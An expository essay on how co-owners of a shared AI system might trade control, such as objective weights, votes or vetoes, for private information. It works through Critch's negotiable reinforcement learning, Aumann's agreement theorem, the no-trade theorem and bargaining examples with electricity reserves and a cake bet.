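# Trading control for information among co-owners of an AI system

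## The problem: owners who share an AI system but not what they know

Co-owners of an AI system trade control for information when one gives up some say over what the system does in return for another's knowledge, which helps the system decide better. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, described such a trade in a paragraph headed "Information trade". Alice and Bob own a machine that acts for both of them, and Alice knows that Bob has made observations that she has not. She will therefore treat Bob's beliefs as evidence about the world, and she may want access to whatever they are based on. Critch suggested that, to get this access, she might accept a lower weight, which is the number that sets how much the machine counts her interests relative to Bob's.

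The suggestion addresses a gap in the paper's argument. Andrew Critch, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, asked how a machine should serve two owners who disagree about the facts. He proved that an efficient machine must shift weight over time toward the owner whose beliefs better predict what it observes. The proof assumes that each owner already knows what the other believes and no longer wishes to revise his or her own view in response. Critch calls this assumption critical, but it is unrealistic when one owner, Bob, has seen more than the other, Alice. Alice would then lose priority because she lacked information that Bob could have shared with her.

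Critch suggested a procedure in which each owner would state a posterior (the probabilities that a party holds after taking the evidence into account) as a function of the other's posterior. A fixed-point theorem would then give a stable pair, at which neither owner would revise further. However, Critch points out that several stable pairs may exist. In the extreme case where Alice would adopt any probability that Bob held, and Bob any that Alice held, every probability they agree on is stable and the method doesn't select one. The method also covers only what the two believe, so it doesn't determine how much weight Alice should give up in exchange.

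Critch listed six open problems in rising order of difficulty and put information trade third, as easier than getting owners to report honestly. That ranking looks optimistic, because the trade also depends on honest reporting when Alice cannot check what Bob tells her.

### Later work on the trade

MIRI conceded in *New paper*, its announcement of the result, that it was "not clear" how owners should carry out such trades in practice. As of December 2026, no standard mechanism for them appears to exist. Critch and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, returned to the problem in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) but only restated it, listing as future work the sharing of information "perhaps in exchange for adjustments to the weights". In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018,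 Desai, Critch and Russell built a small working system that shifts its weights as the theorem requires, but they kept a common-knowledge assumption and did not address the trade.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang, 2020) presents a way for several people to reveal their preferences truthfully to one robot. Each person first does some work for their own benefit, and the robot infers from it what they want. This works if people earn enough of their rewards through their own actions, but it reveals preferences, whereas Alice wants to trade for facts. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda that Critch wrote with David Krueger in the same year, still treated information sharing as a problem to start work on. It calls for systems whose stakeholders do not regret having shared information, just as honest bidders in a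 well-designed auction do not regret their bids.

Several papers from 2026 study related problems, but not the exchange of control for information between co-owners. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, model one assistant that serves several users, each with private information, by maximising a weighted sum of their interests. The weights are set outside the model, and users cannot trade them. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, studies how a designer can use future permissions to draw out private information, which is similar to exchanging control for information. In Tian's model, however, the informed party is the AI agent, and it faces one designer instead of a fellow owner.

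The closest related work may be *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), which considers systems that combine models from many contributors. Contributing a model brings control, because contributors gain a claim on how others use the system and can attach conditions or withdraw their model. But the paper's suggested formula for rewarding each contributor's marginal impact divides only the proceeds, not the control.

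### Why parties would share a system

The trade assumes that the parties want to share one system. In one of Critch's examples, two nations, allies or adversaries, must decide whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI system together. If they cannot agree on what it should do, each builds its own and they race, which leaves both less time to make their systems safe. In another example, a couple buys a household robot, which has to compromise when they give it conflicting commands. They might face what Critch calls "domestic disputes between domestic robots" if they each bought their own.

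Cost is a simpler reason to share ownership. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, and infers that mid-sized economies probably cannot build frontier systems alone. It suggests that these states pool specialised data as well as resources, in which case each partner would bring private information to the venture from the start.

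Experiments also provide some evidence that one system can serve several people better than several systems can. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave groups of simulated users a shared resource too small for all their requests. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model, a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, while a team with one agent per user achieved 30 per cent, even though its agents could message each other. The single agent also did better in the other three settings, which involved a clinic's calendar, group bookings and a queue of software changes.

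Better instructions closed the gap in the clinic, where they raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3. Separate systems with good rules can therefore be a serious alternative to a shared one, and a co-owner who has that alternative can ask for better terms. No one in these experiments owned the agent or bargained over it, so the results bear on the value of sharing but don't show whether owners could agree on terms.

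### The forms that control can take

A decision right is the power to decide something about the shared system. Economists have long treated such rights as separable from knowledge. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) traces the idea through Herbert Simon, Michael Jensen and William Meckling to Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the actual control over what happens. Bob may have little formal authority but a lot of real authority if everyone has to rely on what he knows.

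Co-owners can divide control in at least five ways:

- A weight in the system's objective: the household robot counts one partner's wishes at 0.6 and the other's at 0.4.
- A vote: three companies each have one vote on whether to release a new version, and two votes carry the motion.
- A veto: a shutdown needs the consent of every overseer, so any one of them can block it.
- Sole say over a domain: one hospital decides how the system uses patient records, and its partner decides everything else.
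- An ownership share: a company holds 30 per cent of the joint venture that owns the system, with the profits and votes that go with that stake.

Real proposals mix these forms. ARCHES considers both the shutdown rule in the list and its opposite, under which any single overseer can order a shutdown. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research organisation Forethought, sketches a joint project to build artificial general intelligence among the United States and a group of allied and chip-producing countries. Its core idea is to give the other countries influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

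Some forms of control are easier to trade for information than others. Alice can give up 0.05 of a weight, but a veto can't be divided. On the other hand, a court can see whether a company ignored a veto, while a weight is worth something only if the system applies it. Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models and found that leading ones often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted. This evidence is indirect because the test used ranks of authority, not fine numerical weights, but a co-owner who accepts weight in exchange for information would want proof that the system applies it.

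### What the parties trade, and what a good trade requires

Private information is anything relevant to the system's choices that one co-owner knows and the others do not. Some of it is checkable, meaning that the receiver can verify it once the sender shows it, as with a dataset or a safety test record. Other private information, such as a judgment or a forecast, is uncheckable because the receiver must take the sender's word for it.

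Checking can stop a co-owner from inventing information, but not from concealing it. Tian uses "verification" for limits on which claims a party can substantiate, and takes the point from Bergemann, Koh and Morris that these limits are often asymmetric, since a capable agent can pretend to be less capable but a weak one cannot fake a skill it lacks. The same is true of much of what a co-owner might sell. Bob can withhold a test record, but he cannot produce a genuine one if none exists.

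Three standards recur in judging a trade. An arrangement is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one co-owner better off without making another worse off. Critch shows that a policy, meaning a rule for what the system does after each possible history, meets this standard exactly when it maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some pair of non-negative weights that sum to one. Here U₁ is the first owner's utility, E₁ is the expectation under that owner's own beliefs, and the second term does the same for the other owner. The argument is geometric. The system can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities within its reach form a convex shape, and every point on the outer edge of such a shape maximises some weighted sum. This makes weight a natural currency, because changing it moves the system along the efficient edge, from one owner's favourite policy toward the other's.

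Pareto-optimality is not enough to make a trade acceptable to both owners. As Critch notes, a policy that serves the first owner and ignores the second is Pareto-optimal. The second owner would not agree to it, so a trade must also meet the participation constraint, which requires that each party expect to do at least as well inside the arrangement as outside it. Critch uses the negotiation term BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) for what each would get outside.

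The remaining standard is incentive compatibility, which a mechanism meets if each party does best by reporting truthfully. Bargaining often fails to meet it. In Critch's example, Alice overstates how well she could do alone so that Bob will give her more weight.

The standards can also conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a good is worth to them. In general, no mechanism that relies on voluntary participation and gives both sides reason to report their values truthfully can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidizes it. There is no obvious reason why co-owners who bargain over information would avoid this kind of problem.

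### The running example

Suppose Alice and Bob are two electricity companies that share an AI system, which sets the amount of reserve power, x, for the next day. The best amount for Alice equals a state t, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only Bob knows t, because his meters cover the region. His customers suffer more in a blackout, so he wants a reserve of t + b. The number b measures their conflict of interest, which is the distance between the reserves they would choose if both knew t.

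Alice's loss is (x − t)² and Bob's is (x − t − b)². The system puts weight w on Alice and 1 − w on Bob, and picks the x that minimises the weighted sum of the losses. With t known, setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in two lines:

2w(x − t) + 2(1 − w)(x − t − b) = 0

x = t + (1 − w)b

The system starts from Alice's ideal and moves toward Bob's in proportion to Bob's weight. With b = 0.2, t = 0.6 and weights of 0.5 each, Alice wants 0.6, Bob wants 0.8, and the system picks 0.7, so each of them loses 0.1² = 0.01. If Alice's weight falls to 0.25, the system picks 0.75. Her loss rises to 0.0225 and Bob's falls to 0.0025.

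Now suppose Bob keeps t to himself and nobody infers anything from his silence. The system's best option is then to use the average value of t, one half, in place of the true value. This increases each owner's average loss by the variance of t, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. The table shows losses averaged over all values of t, with b = 0.2, excluding any cost of building a system.

| Arrangement | Alice's average loss | Bob's average loss |
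|---|---|---|
| Shared system, w = 0.5, Bob silent | 0.0933 | 0.0933 |
| Shared system, w = 0.5, t known | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Shared system, w = 0.25, t known | 0.0225 | 0.0025 |
| Separate systems, Bob silent | 0.0833 | 0 |

Sharing a system without sharing the information is worse for Alice than having her own, because Bob influences the system and she gets no benefit from what he knows. Bob would know t and get exactly what he wants if he had his own system, so he stays only if a separate system would cost him more than he loses by sharing. Suppose a separate system costs each owner the equivalent of 0.005. At equal weights, Bob loses 0.0100 by sharing, so he leaves. If Alice concedes enough weight to bring w to 0.25, he stays and reveals t, and she still does far better than she would alone. This meets both participation constraints. Other weights would too, and the owners can bargain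 over which to use.

All this assumes that Bob tells the truth. If Alice cannot check t and the system believes whatever Bob reports, he does better by overstating it. Suppose the weights are equal and the true t is 0.6. Bob reports 0.7, and the system adds its usual 0.1 to reach 0.8, which is his ideal. His loss drops to zero and Alice's rises to 0.04. Taking Bob at his word is therefore not incentive-compatible, and once Alice expects him to exaggerate, she will discount what he reports.

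### What a designer has to settle

Anyone who wants to arrange such a trade faces a series of questions, roughly in this order:

1. Does Bob disagree with Alice because he has seen something that she has not, or because he reads the same evidence differently? Only in the former case does he have information to sell.
2. If Alice can check what Bob offers, how much control should she give for it?
3. If she cannot check it, should she ask for his advice or hand him the decision?
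4. Can she pay him with control over later decisions, and what would hold her to the promise?
5. Would both do better if one of them bought the other out?
6. How much of what he knows should Bob reveal?
7. Once he has revealed it, what stops Alice from using it for her own gain and at his expense?

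## Telling a difference of evidence from a difference of opinion

Two co-owners can disagree about the facts because one has seen evidence that the other has not, or because they started from different priors, the probabilities that each assigned before seeing the evidence. The designer needs to know which, because the remedies are nearly opposite. Owners with different priors can bet control of the system, and each will expect to gain. But if one owner knows more, the other should refuse the same bet.

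### Betting with control

Critch's theorem on shifting weights, which Critch and Russell later restated, applies to owners who hold different priors and have finished learning from each other. In its exact form, a Pareto-optimal system multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that this owner gave to what the system then observed. After a history h of observations and actions, it picks the action that maximises

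w₁P₁(h)E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂P₂(h)E₂[U₂ | h]

P₁(h) is the probability that the first owner assigned to the observations in h, taking the system's actions as given. E₁[U₁ | h] is the utility that owner expects after h. The second term does the same for the other owner. If a policy breaks this rule, both owners would welcome some change to it in advance. If the owners share the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and the weights keep their starting values.

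The proof turns two decision problems into one. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some pair of weights. This sum is also the policy's expected payoff for a single imaginary decision-maker who faces a hidden coin toss. With probability w₁ the coin lands on Alice's side, and then the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. With probability w₂ it lands on Bob's side, and his beliefs and utility apply instead. A policy is therefore Pareto-optimal for the two owners when it is optimal for this decision-maker. The decision-maker never sees the coin but can learn about it, and the shifting weights are the revised probabilities of the two sides. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the probability of Alice's side after history h is proportional to w₁P₁(h).

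Both papers use a cake as their example. Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to see a cake, and it can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. Each owner values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

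The shifting weights produce this bet automatically. If the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, the system multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, giving 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. With a weight of r on Alice, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20, so Alice gets the whole cake once r passes two-thirds. A system with weights fixed at 0.5 would split the cake whatever its colour, and no other fixed weight gives both owners 27 either.

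Milder disagreements can leave the decision unchanged. If each owner were only 60 per cent sure, a red cake would move the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the system would still split the cake. But the shifts accumulate. With the original 90 per cent beliefs, a second red cake raises Alice's weight to about 0.99 if both owners treat the cakes as independent. Over a long contract, an owner who keeps forecasting worse than the other ends up with almost no control.

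### A small test, and the loser's reason to leave

Desai and colleagues tried the rule in FrozenLake, a standard toy environment in which a system moves across a grid toward a goal. They gave the grid two goals, one for each owner. The first owner believed that every move would succeed, while the second believed the ice was slippery and each move had a 20 per cent chance of landing the system on a neighbouring square it had not chosen.

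In one trial the ice was not slippery. The system set off toward the second owner's goal, but each successful move was evidence against that owner's beliefs. By frame 9 it had made eight successful moves in a row, which had a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, under the second owner's beliefs and 1 under the first owner's. The first owner's weight had therefore grown about sixfold relative to the second's, and the system turned toward the first owner's goal.

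In the other trial the ice was slippery and the first move went wrong. The first owner had considered this impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero at once. The rule only multiplies weights, so a weight of zero stays at zero. An owner who claims to be certain of something therefore loses all control for good if it turns out to be false.

The researchers also estimated the future reward the losing owner would expect at each step, by running 100 simulations under that owner's beliefs. In the trial without slipping, the second owner's estimate held up until frame 9 and then dropped sharply. Desai and colleagues warn that parties in this position "may be tempted to end cooperation". The simulated loser still believes the ice is slippery, so it would attribute the eight successful moves to bad luck. Critch and Russell had already said that the benefits of such contracts depend on the owners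 being willing to uphold them after the implicit bets are settled. Any scheme that rewards good forecasts with later control has the same weakness.

This is thin evidence about real owners. The experiment consists of two runs on one small grid, and it confirms that a program can carry out the rule. The risk of exit is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because its owners are assumptions in a program and cannot leave. One of the conference's reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues asked for stronger tests in other environments. Another doubted that people would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough, and thought that they often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one.

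### When Bob has seen the cake

Now suppose Alice and Bob share a prior. Both know the baker makes nine red cakes for every green one, but Bob has also looked into the kitchen. He proposes the same bet as before. From the prior alone, Alice expects 27 from the bet, compared with 20 from an even split. However, Bob would propose it only if he had seen a green cake, because he would get nothing if the cake were red. Alice can infer from his offer that she would lose, so she should refuse and insist on the split.

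Alice would do badly here if the designer applied the shifting weights to the owners' current beliefs. When the green cake appeared, the system would multiply her weight by 0.1 and Bob's by 1. Equal weights would become 0.09 and 0.91, and Bob would get the whole cake, although he and Alice agree completely about the baker. The theorem does not cover this case, because Alice would revise her beliefs immediately if she knew what Bob believed.

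The game theorist Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. The posteriors are common knowledge when both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

The proof starts with the set of situations that remain possible given only what is common knowledge. Alice's private information divides this set into parts, and her posterior must be the same in every part because it is common knowledge. The probability of the event over the whole set is an average of her posteriors across the parts, so it equals Alice's posterior. The same argument with Bob's information shows that it equals Bob's posterior. Because Alice and Bob share a prior, they assign the event the same probability over the whole set, so their posteriors must match.

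Aumann illustrates the result with a coin. Two people think every possible bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. This is harder if neither knows how many times the other has tossed, because three heads in four tosses also give 2/3 but are stronger evidence than a single head. They may then need several rounds of exchange, but the theorem implies that they will keep revising until they agree.

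Alice and Bob's disagreement about the cake could also come from different evidence. Suppose they both start out thinking red and green equally likely, and each gets a separate glimpse in bad light that is right nine times in ten. Alice sees red and Bob sees green, so Alice is 90 per cent sure of red and Bob is 90 per cent sure of green, as in the original example. But once they tell each other what they saw, both return to 50 per cent. The bet is then worth only 15 to each, and they should split the cake. So a designer who knows only the owners' probabilities can't tell whether to let them bet.

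Aumann's theorem also shows when the shifting weights are appropriate. Under Critch's common-knowledge assumption, owners with a common prior would already agree, so any disagreement must come from different priors or faulty reasoning. Aumann allows for faulty reasoning, noting that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias.

### Why private information makes bets fail

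*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) extends the argument from beliefs to trades. Its no-trade theorem concerns risk-averse traders whose holdings are already Pareto-optimal when private information arrives. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone would accept it, then nobody gains from it, and strictly risk-averse traders make no trade at all. Because their holdings were already efficient, they would trade only if they hoped to win a bet, and the other side's willingness to take that bet is evidence that they would lose it.

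The theorem allows traders to disagree about how likely each state of the world is, as long as they agree about how likely each piece of evidence would be in each state. Milgrom and Stokey call such beliefs concordant. This suggests that Alice and Bob can bet on their different priors when they write the contract, and that evidence either receives privately afterwards gives them no reason for a new bet, as long as they agree on what such evidence means.

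An example in the paper shows how much reasoning this can take. Two people consider a one-dollar bet, and one of five signals occurs. Neither knows exactly which signal occurred, but each can narrow it down to a group.

| Signal | Probability | Chance that the first bettor wins | First bettor knows it is | Second bettor knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
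| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose signal 3 occurs. Going only by what they know, each bettor estimates a two-thirds chance of winning and accepts the bet. Both still accept if each also considers whether the other, judging naively, would agree to it.

The bettors lose their reason to bet once each considers what the other's acceptance would imply. The second bettor refuses on signal 1, which strongly favours the first. So when the first bettor knows only that the signal is 1 or 2, the second's acceptance would mean that it is 2, where the first would probably lose. The first therefore refuses whenever the signal is 1 or 2. Likewise, the first refuses on signal 5, so the second refuses whenever the signal is 4 or 5. Only signal 3 remains, where the odds are even, and anyone even slightly averse to risk declines.

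Real owners may stop reasoning earlier and accept the bet. That would be a weak argument for betting as a way to reward information, because Bob would profit only if Alice failed to think the bet through. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) draws attention to the question this raises, which appears at the end of Milgrom and Stokey's paper: "Why do traders bother to gather information if they cannot profit from it?"

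The no-trade theorem does not rule out deals in which co-owners exchange information that benefits them both. The colour of the cake affects only who gets what, so information about it is useful only for winning bets. In the electricity example, both owners lose less on average when the system can use t, so there is a gain to divide. Alice therefore has a reason to offer Bob something in return for disclosing t, even though she has no reason to bet with him about it.

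Timing still matters, because Bob's willingness to trade can depend on what he knows. If the weights are equal and Bob stays silent, the system picks a reserve of 0.6. When t is 0.4, that reserve is already Bob's ideal, so he would rather stay silent than reveal t, even in exchange for a weight of 0.75. The owners avoid this problem if they sign before Bob reads his meters, when both gain on average from the trade.

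### Are bets on different beliefs real improvements?

Even when the owners truly hold different priors, a bet may not make them better off. Whatever the true probability of a red cake, the two owners' expected utilities add up to 30 under the bet and 40 under the even split. Each owner expects 27 only because they use different probabilities, which cannot both be right.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a small traditional country supports a bridge to its fast-modernising neighbour. One group wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to end it. The other wants to keep it and expects the bridge to bring a little convenience and no upheaval. Mongin argues that an international body willing to build the bridge should give this unanimity no weight, because the two groups'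 reasons conflict. *Philippe Mongin*, an account of his work, mentions another case, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turn the objection into a test. They accept a change as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it and some single belief would lead them all to prefer it. Nobody has to hold that belief. The cake bet fails because Alice would prefer it to the split only if the probability of red were above two-thirds, and Bob only if it were below one-third.

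A deal can pass even when the parties' beliefs differ. In one of their examples, a founder gives her start-up a 90 per cent chance of success and an investor gives it 30 per cent. The investor puts in $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. This deal passes because both would still want it if the investor shared the founder's estimate. The sale of Bob's meter readings also passes if the owners sign in advance, because both gain on average under their shared prior.

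The bet has a good defense. Mongin asks what an outside observer should conclude from people's preferences, and he separates this from what people may decide for themselves. He thinks spurious agreement poses a problem for democratic sovereignty without calling it into question. Alice and Bob are deciding for themselves, and a designer who forbids every bet may have no arrangement that meets both participation constraints.

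The alternative to sharing may also be a worse bet. Suppose owners who fail to agree will race for the whole cake, each is 80 per cent sure of winning, and each loses 2 by racing. Each then values the race at 0.8 × 30 − 2 = 22, so neither will accept an even split worth 20, but both will accept the bet worth 27. The single-belief test now compares the bet with the race. At even odds on both the colour and the winner, the bet is worth 15 to each owner and the race 13. The bet passes because it avoids the 2 that each owner would lose by racing.

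This reply is persuasive for owners who risk only what is theirs, but weaker for institutions. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone defending a private person's right to bet on his or her own beliefs, though they do not take that view themselves. They cannot imagine the same defence of a pension fund that gambles with its members' money. Governments and companies that share an AI system are closer to the pension fund. For them, a designer could limit how far the weights move. The owners would give up gains they expect, but the loser of a bet would keep some control and so have a reason to stay. In the cake example, a ceiling just below two-thirds on either owner's weight would prevent the bet altogether.

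Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people who do not reason with definite probabilities. That probably describes most owners of a new technology.

### Questions for the designer

Many disagreements will mix evidence and opinion. It makes sense to deal with the evidence first, paying for it if necessary, and then allow bets only on what the owners still disagree about. The designer can't simply ask Bob which kind of disagreement it is, because if Bob has seen a green cake, he does best to claim that he always expected green ones.

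Agreement needs checking too. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, and each puts the ball back. An observer asks them privately whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Both answer odd. Only someone who drew a white ball would say this, because they expect the other person to have drawn black. The observer can therefore infer that both drew white, so the total is two, which is even. A shared system that averaged their opinions would wrongly answer odd.

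These questions should help to separate the two cases:

- Can either owner point to something that the other has not seen? The designer should ask for the records behind an estimate as well as the number, because one toss and four tosses can produce the same number.
- Do the estimates move when the owners exchange them? Movement suggests that each is learning from the other's evidence. If they trust each other and still disagree after several rounds, different priors or suspected bias are more likely.
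- Do they draw the same conclusions from the same evidence? The designer could give both owners a set of old cases with the outcomes removed and compare their forecasts. If these match, a disagreement about the current case probably comes from something that only one of them knows.
- Did Bob hold his view before he could have had private evidence for it? A dated forecast from before his meters were running is better support for a difference of opinion than his word is now.
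- Does Alice still want the bet after she learns how keen Bob is? If his eagerness worries her, she suspects that he knows something, and she should try to buy the information instead.
- Would the answer change what the system does, or only who benefits? If it would change only who benefits, as with the colour of the cake, Alice has no reason to give up control to learn it.

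## Setting a price in control when the information can be checked

Once Alice has a reason to buy Bob's information, they need to agree on a price. This is simplest when the information can be checked. The two electricity companies can then set a price in weight, as long as they do so before Bob takes his reading.

### The most Alice should pay

Suppose the conflict of interest is larger than before, with b = 0.5, and each owner starts with a weight of 0.5. Without Bob's information, each owner loses an average of 1/12 from guessing t and 1/16 from the compromise between them, or about 0.146 in total. If Bob reveals t and the weights stay the same, each owner loses only the 1/16 (0.0625) from the compromise.

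If the owners also change Alice's weight to w, she loses 0.25(1 − w)² and Bob loses 0.25w². Alice gains from a deal if her loss is below 0.146, which requires a weight above about 0.24. Bob gains if her weight is below about 0.76. The bargaining range, where both prefer a deal to no deal, lies between those two weights. Alice should therefore give up at most about 0.26, slightly more than half of her weight.

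The same steps give a general formula. If Alice starts with a weight of w₀ and the information would cut her average loss by V, the lowest weight she should accept is

1 − √((1 − w₀)² + V/b²)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the example V is 1/12. If Bob's meters removed only part of the uncertainty, V would be smaller and so would the price. The conflict of interest matters as well:

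| Conflict of interest (b) | Lowest weight Alice should accept | Most she should give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The information saves Alice 1/12 in every row, but the value of weight changes. Each unit of weight moves the reserve by b, so weight matters more when the owners want very different reserves. If b is a third or less, Alice is better off giving up all her weight than going without the information. Owners should therefore give up less control for the same information when they disagree more sharply.

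### The least Bob should accept

Bob gains 1/12 from disclosure even if he gets nothing in return, because his customers also suffer when the system guesses. He would even give up some of his own weight to have the system use his reading. So he can't justify a price as compensation for a loss from disclosure. To get a price, he has to threaten to withhold the reading, and Alice has to believe he would do it.

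This changes if disclosure has a real cost. Suppose installing the meters and preparing the data costs Bob the equivalent of 0.1, more than the 0.083 he gains from disclosure. Disclosure is then worthwhile for him only if the deal leaves Alice with less than about 0.43, so she must give up at least 0.07. Bob can support a demand of that size with invoices, which makes it much easier to defend than a bare threat.

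Compensating an owner with weight also wastes some of the gain. When Alice's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4, she loses 0.0275 and Bob gains only 0.0225. The waste grows with the square of the weight she gives up, so if her weight falls to 0.25, she loses 0.078 and Bob gains 0.047. If the owners can pay each other money, it makes sense to use weight up to a small amount and money beyond that.

### Why a threat to stay silent is often weak

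Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who can prove what he says about his product but may also say nothing. Buyers expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable. The seller in Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* (1981) reveals everything he knows for much the same reason.

The same argument applies to the electricity companies. Bob wants a larger reserve than Alice does, so he wants to show a high reading and hide a low one. Suppose he has taken the reading, the owners have no deal, and the weights are equal. If Bob shows the reading t, he loses 0.0625 whatever t is. If he stays silent and the system infers nothing from his silence, it sets a reserve of 0.75. He then loses more than 0.0625 whenever t is above 0.5, so he would show any reading above 0.5.

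Silence then implies that t is below 0.5, so the system should revise its estimate of t to 0.25 and set a reserve of 0.5. But at that reserve Bob does better to show any reading above 0.25, so silence implies that t is below 0.25. The cutoff halves at each step, and in the limit Bob shows every reading except zero without receiving any control in return.

This changes how much weight Bob can get for revealing t, because the value of a deal depends on what happens without one. If Alice expects Bob to reveal t anyway, she has no reason to give up any weight for it. This argument holds only if the information can be checked, since Bob could otherwise claim a high reading whatever the true one was.

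It also needs Alice to know that Bob has the evidence. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that his meters failed and he has nothing to show. His silence is then a weaker sign of a low reading, and he can safely hide any t below about 0.41. Even if she is 90 per cent sure that he has a reading, he can hide any t below about 0.24, so a small doubt restores a good part of his threat.

The inference also fails or weakens in other circumstances:

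- Disclosure is costly. Bob may then keep quiet about a moderately good reading because showing it isn't worth the expense.
- Bob has an innocent reason for silence, such as a promise to his customers to keep their data private.
- Alice doesn't know which way Bob leans. If he might want either a larger or a smaller reserve than she does, she can't tell which readings he would hide.
- The system doesn't draw the inference. If its rules tell it to use one half whenever no reading arrives, Bob can hide low readings without penalty.

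The owners control the last of these, since they write the system's rules. If the system treats silence as bad news, Bob earns nothing from his meters, and he won't install them if they cost more than they save him. His most believable threat is to refuse to collect the information at all, which he can do only before he has spent the money. Once the meters are running, their cost is sunk and he is back to revealing t for free. Owners who want to encourage this kind of investment should therefore agree on a price in control before the meters are installed.

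### Dividing the gain

The bargaining range limits the price but doesn't fix it. One common way to choose a point in the range is the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Alternatively, one side makes a final offer that the other can only accept or refuse, so the proposer offers barely enough for the other to accept. The table gives Alice's weight after each kind of bargain, assuming that without a deal the system never learns t.

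| How the owners settle | Alice's weight if the information costs Bob nothing | Alice's weight if it costs him 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes a final offer | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Bob makes a final offer | 0.24 | 0.24 |

If Bob loses nothing by providing the information, the Nash solution leaves the weights unchanged. The two owners gain equally from disclosure, so even a fully believable threat to withhold gets Bob no extra control. If he loses 0.1 by providing it, he gains about 0.16 in weight, which makes up for his loss and gives him a share of the remaining gain.

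A final offer is much harsher. If Alice can make one and the information costs Bob nothing, she can make him give up some control in order to inform the system. But co-owners will rarely believe that an offer is final, because they have to keep working together and would both want to reopen talks after a refusal. A final offer is also risky when the proposer doesn't know the other side's limit. If Alice offers to keep a weight of 0.43 and Bob's true cost is 0.11, he refuses, and they miss a deal that would have suited them both.

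The Nash solution seems the better default for owners who expect to trade again, but each side still has an interest in disputing what would happen without a deal. Bob will insist that he would keep the information to himself, and Alice will insist that he would share it anyway.

### Why weights and domains are easier to trade than vetoes

If the price is 0.07 or 0.16, Alice can transfer exactly that much weight to Bob. The owners can also choose a domain whose importance matches the price and give Bob sole say over it. For example, Alice might let Bob decide how the system schedules maintenance in his region and keep her say over everything else. Votes are less convenient because, with three votes under majority rule, an owner who goes from one vote to two gains full control.

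The value of a veto depends on how well the owners can bargain afterwards. *When Should Control Be Shared?* (Meyersson Milgrom, Milgrom and Singh, 2022) compares a firm whose managers decide alone with one in which a stakeholder, such as a lender, can veto their proposals. In the paper's model, every proposal shifts some wealth from the stakeholder to the managers. The managers always know how much, but the stakeholder only sometimes does. A veto stops all the bad proposals, but it can also block good ones.

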